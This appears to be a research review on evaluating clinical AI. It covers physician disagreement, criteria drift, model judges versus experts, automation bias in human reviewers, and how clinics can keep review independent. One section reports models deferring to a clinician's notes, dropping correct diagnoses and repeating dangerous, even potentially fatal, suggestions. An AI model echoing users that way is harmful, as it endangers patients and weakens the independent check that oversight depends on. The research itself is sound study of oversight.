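Borgohain and Mariathas used HealthBench to study why physicians disagree. Their data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. Nearly every case had exactly two reviewers, and the reviewers split on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the verdicts were passes, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4. OpenAI's clinicians agreed at about the same rate on mental-health answers, 71% to 77% of the time.

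The analysis divides the variation in the verdicts into three parts:

- The physician accounts for 2.4%, because some physicians are stricter than others across the board.
- The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet.
- The remaining 81.8% belongs to the individual case, meaning this answer, this criterion and this physician's reaction to the two together.

Not all of that 81.8% is disagreement, since two physicians can agree that one answer meets a criterion and another does not. The rate at which pairs of physicians split suggests that disagreement over the same case makes up roughly 60% of all the variation. The small share attributed to physicians is the more useful finding. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians whose grading stood out, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. A clinic with similar reviewers would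 gain almost nothing by excluding the harshest one.

Reviewers disagreed more when a conversation lacked context or was unclear than when the medicine was uncertain. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked some of the conversations as lacking context or ambiguously worded, and others as medically uncertain even with all the facts. Reviewers disagreed on 13.2% of cases with neither problem and on 13.4% of cases where the only problem was medical uncertainty. Where context was missing or the wording was unclear, they disagreed on 28.0%, which is 2.55 times the odds for cases with neither problem. If a patient writes that her ankle is still swollen but doesn't mention whether she can walk on it, one doctor may assume that she can and another that she can't, and so they may grade the same reply differently. When the medicine itself is uncertain, both doctors may know that and agree that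 the reply should say so.

Missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases would split reviewers, using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their best model scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A clinic therefore has no easy way to pick out the drafts that need a second reader, and must have two people read a random sample to find out how often they differ.

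### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs and drafts several automatic checks for each criterion. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine people who built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The outputs came from GPT-3.5, which was asked to name up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence and leave out hashtags.

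Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not expected, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Others realised that they had not decided whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike". One participant twice failed an output that they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Participants who graded first still revised their criteria later.

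The participants were developers who answered a post on Twitter, and their sessions were short. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each participant wrote criteria for three tasks, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three AI answers. Five language models did the same.

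Before seeing any answers, the experts wrote criteria that drew on their training. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and of protein. Lay people wanted plain language and clear layout, while the models' criteria mostly restated the prompt. After reading the answers, experts and lay people added criteria for what was wrong or missing. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet because an answer had done so. The models' new criteria mostly described what was already in the answers, and some contradicted the experts. One model's criterion called for an answer to explain the link between refined grains and the glycemic index, but a dietitian wanted the answer not to use the term "glycemic index".

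A rubric tends to miss failures its writers did not foresee unless someone revises it after seeing outputs. The writers also learn how strictly they mean a rule only when they have to judge a borderline case. If a clinic's rubric requires drafts to "mention follow-up", the reviewers will find out whether they agree on what that means when they first see a draft that ends "contact us if needed".

Seeing a model's outputs before writing criteria can also narrow what experts look for. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions before they saw any answers, and only 0.6 afterwards. Criteria about whether the answer was easy to understand rose from none to 4.2. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write a first set of criteria from the task alone and then, if there is money for it, revise it against real outputs. Lay people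 can contribute during usability tests, and models can check that the rubric covers everything in the prompt and help people turn vague preferences into testable statements. Nobody has yet tried this sequence in a working organisation, and the study did not test whether it makes grades more reliable.

Experts can follow the hamel.dev advice to take notes on a first batch before writing the rubric, provided they first write down what they expect in a good answer. Unless reviewers regrade earlier drafts after each change to the rubric, a fall in the pass rate may only reflect stricter grading.

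### How closely model judges match experts

In 2024, Annalisa Szymanski and other researchers asked model judges and specialists to choose between two answers to each of a set of questions about diet or mental health. The models and specialists chose the same answer 68% of the time on diet and 64% on mental health. Those models are long out of date, and model judges in medicine have since agreed more closely with experts.

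In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can write rubrics in addition to applying them. They used 823 segments of medical visits, 736 of them real, to evaluate Hyperscribe, a system that turns recordings of visits into entries in the patient's record. For each case, two clinicians separately compared three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted a rubric only if a model that applied it three times always scored the best note above the worst. OpenAI's o3 model also wrote a rubric for each case, but its rubrics did not go through this check. The same scoring model then used all the rubrics to rank ten notes per case from each of seven successive versions of Hyperscribe.

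The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Median note score | Tau, two clinicians' rubrics | Tau, clinician's and model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
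| Last three | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

With the later versions, the model's rubric agreed with a clinician's rubric at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. About two-thirds of this change came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. Shah and colleagues attribute this drop to ceiling compression, meaning that when nearly every note is good, the differences are small and reviewers rank the notes differently. One clinician described the task as looking for "a distinction without meaningful difference." The model's agreement with clinicians also rose a little, so ceiling compression does not explain the whole change.

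The design favours the model in two ways. First, a model ranked the ten notes using the clinicians' rubrics, and clinicians never ranked the notes themselves, so no comparison would reveal an error that this scorer always misses. Second, only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians wrote passed the acceptance test, so the study kept the clinical judgements that a model could carry out. The clinicians found treatment plans, speaker identity and the patient's emotions hardest to turn into criteria. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the work and employed or contracted four of the people who wrote the paper.

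A model's rubric still cost only two cents, while an accepted clinician rubric took about 18 minutes and cost $29.50 at $100 an hour. Shah and colleagues suggest using model-written rubrics for routine checks of new versions, with enough clinician-written ones to show whether the model's rubrics still agree with experts.

Judging research is harder for models. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), human reviewers and models ranked proposals that addressed the same research question. The best model, GPT-4.1, had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.42 with the human panel, compared with 0.57 for individual reviewers. If there were no ties, the model would have ordered about 71% of pairs the same way as the panel, and individual reviewers about 79%. The models came closest to people on detail and clarity, and were further from them on novelty and feasibility.

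*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tests models on a similar choice with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the proposal that experts preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had improved at most other tasks by then, so a clinic can't assume that a newer model is a better judge.

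Training a model on experts' ratings can help it predict their judgments. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that a small open model trained on scientists' ratings of research ideas predicted which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and on whether the question was novelty, feasibility or chance of success. Human reviewers agreed with one another about 61% of the time. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found that swapping the order of two options changed many models' answers. Its test therefore asks every question in both orders and counts a model as right only if it is right both times, so random guessing scores 25%. A clinic that asks a model to choose between two drafts should also ask in both orders.

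### When experts prefer the model's reviews

A late 2026 comparison from Harvard seems to contradict these results. Gary King and Steven Worthington run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review colleagues' draft papers before journal submission. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each. Times Higher Education reported that three former editors of leading journals compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, chose the AI review in every pair. King had expected to find good reasons for human reviewing.

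The 87% figure represents 26 of 30 judgements, made by three editors who each assessed the same ten pairs. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 70% to 95%, but the real uncertainty is greater because there were only ten pairs. Still, the result clearly favours the AI reviews, and the human reviewers were well-paid academics whose work journal editors had praised.

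The editors judged the reviews by rapidPeer's own criteria, which cover things such as a paper's methods, sources and framing. In *TASTE* and *Beyond Better Ideas*, the model had to decide which of two pieces of work was better. A thorough and tactful critique can list every weakness in a paper without giving an editor a sound view of whether the paper matters. The results are therefore compatible if models are good at finding and explaining faults but worse at weighing them. In a clinic, a model may write a more useful critique of a draft than a tired nurse and still be a poor choice for deciding which drafts are safe to send. The editors also did not check whether the criticisms in the reviews were right. King and Worthington themselves warn that AI reviews could push science towards conventional ideas.

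GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reviews in every case, while the editors made some exceptions, so its judgments could not substitute for theirs.

### When the model behind a judge changes

Model providers withdraw old models, so every organisation with a model judge will eventually have to replace it. There is little direct evidence of what happens then, but Inspect Evals provides some. Its version of HealthBench uses the smaller GPT-4o mini as the judge instead of GPT-4.1. On all 5,000 conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both versions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from OpenAI's published 0.16 to 0.22. In a test on 250 conversations, o3 fell from 0.60 to 0.505, a difference of more than four times the standard error. The new judge seems to have narrowed the gap between the scores of strong and weak models.

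The difference was larger on the criteria that many physicians had endorsed as essential. The failure rate rose from 8% to 20% for OpenAI's o1 and from 12% to 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge may not be the only cause, since the team also used its own code and fewer conversations. But anyone who compared a new score with a published one would have attributed the difference to the model being tested.

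The Inspect Evals team also compared three small judge models with the physicians' verdicts and found no statistically significant difference between them. Judges with similar overall agreement can still give different scores, because one may be too lenient where another is too strict. In *ClinConsensus*, for example, Zheng and colleagues had two judges, GPT-5.1 and a small open model they trained on physicians' decisions, and GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met. They used GPT-5.1 for the main results because it was stricter and had not been trained on decisions by the test's own physicians.

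Before a clinic switches to a new judge, it should therefore have the old and new models grade the same drafts and compare both models' grades with the experts' verdicts. It also has to measure the new judge's own average error.

### Noise or professional opinion

Disagreement between experts can be read as noise or as a real difference of professional opinion. If it is noise, each reviewer aims at the same right answer and sometimes misses through tiredness, haste or inattention, so adding reviewers brings the group closer to that answer. For example, if three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But two good doctors may also differ over how much risk to accept or how much to tell an anxious patient, and a vote would then only record which view had more supporters.

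The disagreement among HealthBench's physicians could be noise or consistent differences in judgment. The physicians differ little in overall strictness, which might suggest noise. But a physician could be consistently cautious about chest pain and relaxed about rashes, and the analysis would count both habits as part of the individual case. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate noise from consistent differences because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who reexamined a borderline abnormality agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when they grade health answers, much of their disagreement is noise.

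Repeating cases shows whether reviewers disagree because their judgments are inconsistent or because they hold different views. If a reviewer often reverses her own verdict some weeks later, without seeing the first one, the clinic should average more verdicts or make the task easier. If she and her colleague each stand by their verdicts, somebody has to choose between their views. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, argues that the institution should make that choice. Whether a customer service bot should offer a refund straight away is a business decision, and a contractor's majority vote is a poor way to make it. In the clinic, the medical director should decide whether a reply about a mild fever may suggest waiting two days, and the rubric should record the decision.

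Whether disagreement among doctors is noise also affects how to judge a model. If it is noise, a model can agree with each doctor more often than the doctors agree with one another simply because it applies one standard more consistently. Borgohain and Mariathas give this explanation for a medical test in which a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed among themselves. But if the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, a model that matches the majority may be ignoring a reasonable minority view, and a score based on one "correct" answer will count agreement with that minority as an error. Keeping every reviewer's verdict, as well as the final one, lets the clinic tell these situations apart.

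On either reading, agreement does not prove that the experts are right. Tallam's example is a public-service chatbot that explains who qualifies for a benefit but leaves out the deadline for applying. Reviewers whose rubric covers only accuracy will all pass it, and a citizen who follows the advice will miss the deadline. Reference answers can also be wrong, as label errors in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, have shown. Agreement is also weaker evidence when reviewers share a source. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* points out that two reviewers who read the same AI assessment of a paper can repeat its mistakes and miss the same things. An editor would take the matching reports as independent confirmation. The paper suggests giving the AI assessment to only one of the reviewers.

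A clinic needs evidence from outside the review to find out whether experts are right. It can check whether patients who received approved replies called back or went to hospital, and compare a claim about a drug with the current guideline.

### Setting up review in a clinic

To measure how far its reviewers agree, a clinic can have two of them separately grade 50 of the first 200 randomly chosen drafts, which takes two and a half extra hours at three minutes a draft. If they agree on 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The reviewers should see what a doctor answering the patient would see, including the last visit's plan, because missing context is the one cause of disagreement that the clinic can remove directly. A few weeks later, each reviewer can regrade the same 50 drafts without seeing the earlier verdicts.

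The clinic's doctors can first write a one-page rubric from the task alone, before they read any drafts. They then revise it using the first batch, and a named person settles any remaining disagreements. After that, the clinic should change the rubric only between rounds and keep a dated copy of each version.

A model judge should grade the same 50 drafts. Where both reviewers agreed and the judge differs, the judge is probably wrong, and somebody should read each of those drafts. Where the reviewers disagreed, the judge can match only one of them, so its agreement there is weak evidence of how well it grades. If the judge passes several drafts that both reviewers failed, the clinic should not rely on it to screen drafts, even if its overall agreement is high.

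## Experiments on people checking AI output

Comparing a model judge's verdicts with experts' is informative only if the experts reached theirs without the judge's help. Researchers have run controlled experiments on how seeing a model's answer first affects people's judgment of it, and on how often people catch its mistakes.

### When reviewers see the model's answer first

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston. The New York quotations were about health and vaccination, and workers could choose from 20 labels, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw only the quotation, while others also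 saw labels that a language model, usually GPT-4, had suggested.

GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. Workers without them spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York quotation, while workers with them spent 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Workers with suggestions were more confident in their answers, but they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as the others.

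The workers' labels also moved much closer to GPT-4's. Without suggestions, the workers' majority vote included only 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed. With suggestions, it included 81% to 87%, whether or not the workers knew the suggestions came from an AI. The number of quotations labelled as describing a vaccination decision based on data rose from 4 to 19, enough to change a health department's view of why people got vaccinated.

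Showing workers the model's suggestions also inflates the model's score. The researchers graded GPT-4's labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it found. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions.

Suppose a model judge and an unassisted doctor agree on 70 of 100 drafts. If the doctor sees the judge's verdicts first and adopts them on half of the other 30, they will agree on 85. The judge is no better, but it will look better when compared with the clinic's new "human-approved" reference set. Prediction-powered inference would not correct this, because it would measure the judge's error against the doctor's influenced verdicts and underestimate it.

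The unassisted workers often disagreed with one another, so GPT-4 may have corrected some of their mistakes. The experiment can't separate those corrections from cases where workers adopted the model's errors, and neither could a clinic that kept only the final labels. Schroeder and colleagues accept that specialists might resist suggestions better than online workers do, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

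### Checking a model that knows more than the reviewer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people judging a model's answers to questions outside their own knowledge. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was usually but not always right.

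In the first study, 192 online participants answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. On the 192 questions that the model at first got wrong, only 72 participants finished with the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. A more capable model that is consistently wrong would produce fewer contradictions for people to find.

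Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that second analysis in advance. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning made no difference.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's written answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Legal, medical and language experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions useful, so the list may have misdirected the freelancers' research.

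Researching the model's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think participants counted every confirmed detail as support for the conclusion. A false answer usually contains many true statements, so a reviewer who checks them one by one can grow more confident in the wrong answer. The same could happen to a nurse who confirms the dose, the drug's name and the appointment date in a draft that gives the wrong advice.

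Another ten people did the research without any AI answer and scored 73% on average, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer seems to have pulled both weak and strong researchers towards the model's own score of 75%, but this evidence is only suggestive because the group of ten was small and not part of the randomised comparison.

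These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. They suspect that participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and its advantage shrinks as models improve. In a clinic, the advantage will last longest for facts that never reach the model, such as what a patient said on the phone.

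### Physicians working with a language model

Ethan Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. In the first, 50 physicians made diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians using GPT-4 may have scored lower than this because they wrote poor prompts, fixed on their first idea or dismissed good advice that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

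In the second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), 92 physicians decided what to do next for patients in five cases. All could use ordinary sources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts had agreed on the scoring rubrics beforehand. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes to each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

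Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI gives an opinion first. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case on its own, compare its view with the physician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six cases. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote down their own answers using ordinary sources, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

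| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Physicians who then consulted the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But anchoring on an adviser who is usually right improves the average score, and the physicians who saw the AI first scored a statistically significant 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

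The 75% comes from the second group's first answers, so part of the rise to 82% may have come from the physicians looking at the case again. The AI's advice also did some harm. After physicians consulted it, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier trials and also found that clinicians with AI did not always beat AI by itself. Similarly, the HealthBench physicians' edits no longer raised the score of the newest drafts. A human check improves a strong model's output only if the reviewer can recognise its errors, and average scores in trials with mostly good advice are a poor measure of that ability.

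### When the advice is wrong

Researchers have inserted errors into AI advice to measure whether physicians recognise them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the participants had completed 20 hours of AI training and knew they could ignore the AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received sound advice, and the other received advice with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted GPT-4o.

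*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that participants given wrong advice scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower than the comparison group. Both groups had taken the training course, so the trial shows that wrong advice still lowered scores substantially after training, but not whether training reduced the effect.

Physicians can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* includes an account by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School of an experiment with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. The UCHealth staff who used only 12% of the AI's draft replies may have been making the same mistake, or the drafts may have been poor. A general warning to be more sceptical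 would make this error worse, so reviewers need to know which outputs to doubt.

### An AI that must leave the decision to a doctor

In the trials above, the AI advised physicians who had the full written case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by Google researchers, tested an arrangement closer to the draft replies used in clinics. Its system, g-AMIE, interviews the patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second program checks each message for such advice before it is sent. The system then writes a structured note and a proposed message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads these alongside the full conversation, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up.

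Patient actors played 60 scenarios. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians interviewed patients under the same restrictions, and experienced physicians oversaw their work in the same way. Blinded evaluators rated g-AMIE's interviews, notes, diagnoses and plans higher than those of the human groups, and decisions after oversight were also better. Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians less time than a full consultation in earlier research, though that comparison was not part of the randomised design.

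Better final decisions don't prove that the overseers were good at catching errors, because they can also come from better drafts. Omissions are especially easy to overlook. In one example from the study, the system's note didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. Vedadi and colleagues also say that their set-up was unfamiliar to the human clinicians and probably understates what those clinicians can do.

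### Why a second checker may miss the same errors

Suppose a doctor and a model judge check the same batch, which contains 1,000 bad drafts, and each misses 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will miss about a tenth of the 100 that got past the doctor, so about 10 will get past both. If they miss the same 100, the second check will have achieved nothing. Each catches 90% of the bad drafts in either case, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

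Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which researchers ran 27 independently written versions of one program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than unrelated errors would allow, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. In medicine, breast lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. But when researchers compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, the physicians' mistakes differed more from the models' mistakes than the models' mistakes differed from each other. A doctor is therefore likely to be a better check on a model than a second model is.

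Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital should measure this overlap on its own cases before adopting a tool. Clinicians first record their judgement without AI, the model handles the same cases, and experts decide who was right. Their invented example has these results for 1,000 cases:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 | 925 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 | 75 |
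| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

If the errors were unrelated, the two would both be wrong on about 7 in 1,000 cases (9.5% × 7.5%). Here they are both wrong on 15 in 1,000, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number.

That rule would be hard to use. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass it in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. It may also reject useful tools. In the example, the model is right on 80 of the clinician's 95 errors. Exactly one of them is wrong in 140 cases, and the number of errors left depends on how those cases are settled. A clinician who always gives way to the model corrects 80 errors and adopts 60 new ones, which leaves 75. If a third person settles all 140 correctly, only 15 errors remain. Amoei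 and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, and a hospital should count the cost of that before it buys the tool. They have not yet tried the audit, and they know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own cases.

Even errors that start out unrelated can become shared once the two checkers see each other's answers. Everett and colleagues found that the AI in their trial did not give a fully independent second opinion, although they had told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first, and 48% when it had seen the physician's answers.

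*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations, using simulations based on 61 published cases. When a fictional clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that physicians had rated as potentially fatal.

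Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models the researchers tested. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%. More simply, a clinic could ask the model for its answer before showing it anyone else's.

### Loss of skill

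A reviewer who relies on AI for months may become worse at the work, and therefore worse at checking the AI's output. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy and is observational. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths during the examination. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28% of these patients before the AI was introduced and about 22% afterwards.

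The drop is large enough to matter to patients, and loss of skill could explain it. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the AI, and the two periods involved different patients, so changes in who came for examination or how busy the centres were could explain some of the drop.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes an experiment that could settle the question. Some people would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at different, randomly assigned times. The loss of skill is the difference in performance, on the same kind of case, between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. Few trials come close to this design. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help that the paper reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's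 behaviour changes with repeated use. The physicians in the trials of AI order and planted errors handled at most six cases each, far too few to reveal a change that takes months.

### Which safeguards have worked

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer is more useful for measurement than for improving their decisions. Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit for physicians who wrote down their own view first. Recchia and colleagues asked every participant for an initial estimate, and people still moved towards the model's wrong answers. Amoei and colleagues also cite a trial in which teaching medical students to question their first impressions did not reduce their diagnostic errors. But a first verdict recorded without AI remains independent evidence, whatever the reviewer decides later. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians who evaluate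 an AI model used as a judge make their first pass without seeing its scores or one another's.

**Warnings about particular answers.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three models from different developers supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice.

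This is the most encouraging result of the set, but the trial combined two cues, so it is unclear which one helped. The lights also depend on the models behind them. If the three models share an error with the adviser, the physician gets a green light on a wrong answer, which could be worse than no light.

Evidence from the same model has often failed to help people check its output. GPT-4's research questions didn't help people check GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not undo the harm. In another experiment, a model's explanations made physicians more likely to accept its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. Arguments for both answers did better on questions where the model was wrong, perhaps because they gave people something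 to weigh against its preferred answer. For a clinic, the source itself is probably the useful evidence, such as the last visit's plan shown beside the draft, though none of these experiments tested that.

The case for limiting workload is indirect. A research review cited by Recchia and colleagues found that mental load makes automation bias worse. In a survey of 6,695 physicians cited by Amoei and colleagues, those with burnout or fatigue reported more major errors. Neither finding shows how many drafts an hour is too many for a clinic.

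Qazi and colleagues planted errors to measure how physicians respond to bad advice. Their trial doesn't show whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert, but the practice is still useful because it tells a clinic what share of the errors its reviewers catch.

Financial incentives have helped less. The small bonus in Recchia's first study had no effect. In part of the second study, people earned $15 for every correct answer but still grew more confident in the model's mistakes.

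### From volunteers and vignettes to daily work

How large these effects would be on an ordinary working day is hard to say.

Some features of the trials probably make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Errors appeared in a quarter to a half of cases, so participants had more reason to expect one than a nurse who has approved 200 good drafts in a row. Participants also knew they were in a study, had one task at a time and had no patients waiting.

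Other features of these experiments may exaggerate the danger. Physicians may check more carefully when they are responsible for a real prescription than when the case is invented and a wrong diagnosis harms nobody. In practice, they can also ask the patient another question or examine the ankle. The written cases supplied all the facts in advance, and Everett and colleagues note that this leaves out gathering information, which is a large part of diagnosis. Their volunteers may also have liked AI more than most physicians do. Wang and colleagues call for trials in real clinical work. One of the few so far is a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, described in a later section.

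Most of these experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and current systems make fewer mistakes. Reviewers should now see fewer bad answers, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The direction of the effects is therefore more trustworthy than their size. People from several professions moved towards wrong suggestions, even with training, time or pay.

### Keeping reviewers independent in a clinic

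When the clinic's doctors grade a sample of drafts for the reference set, the software should hide the model judge's verdict until they have saved their own. If they change a verdict after seeing the judge's, the clinic should keep both of their verdicts and use the first to calculate agreement. The software should also keep the doctors' verdicts out of the judge's input.

To measure the catch rate, a doctor can write 30 drafts with realistic faults, including omissions, and mix them into one month's review sample, where no patient will receive them. If the reviewers catch 24, their catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error from about 63% to 90%. The clinic can then use this rate to correct its figures. If the reviewers fail 28% of real drafts, the true failure rate is about 35%, provided that they rarely fail a good draft and that the planted faults are about as hard to spot as real ones.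 Repeating the test at the end of a long shift would show whether workload lowers the catch rate in this clinic.

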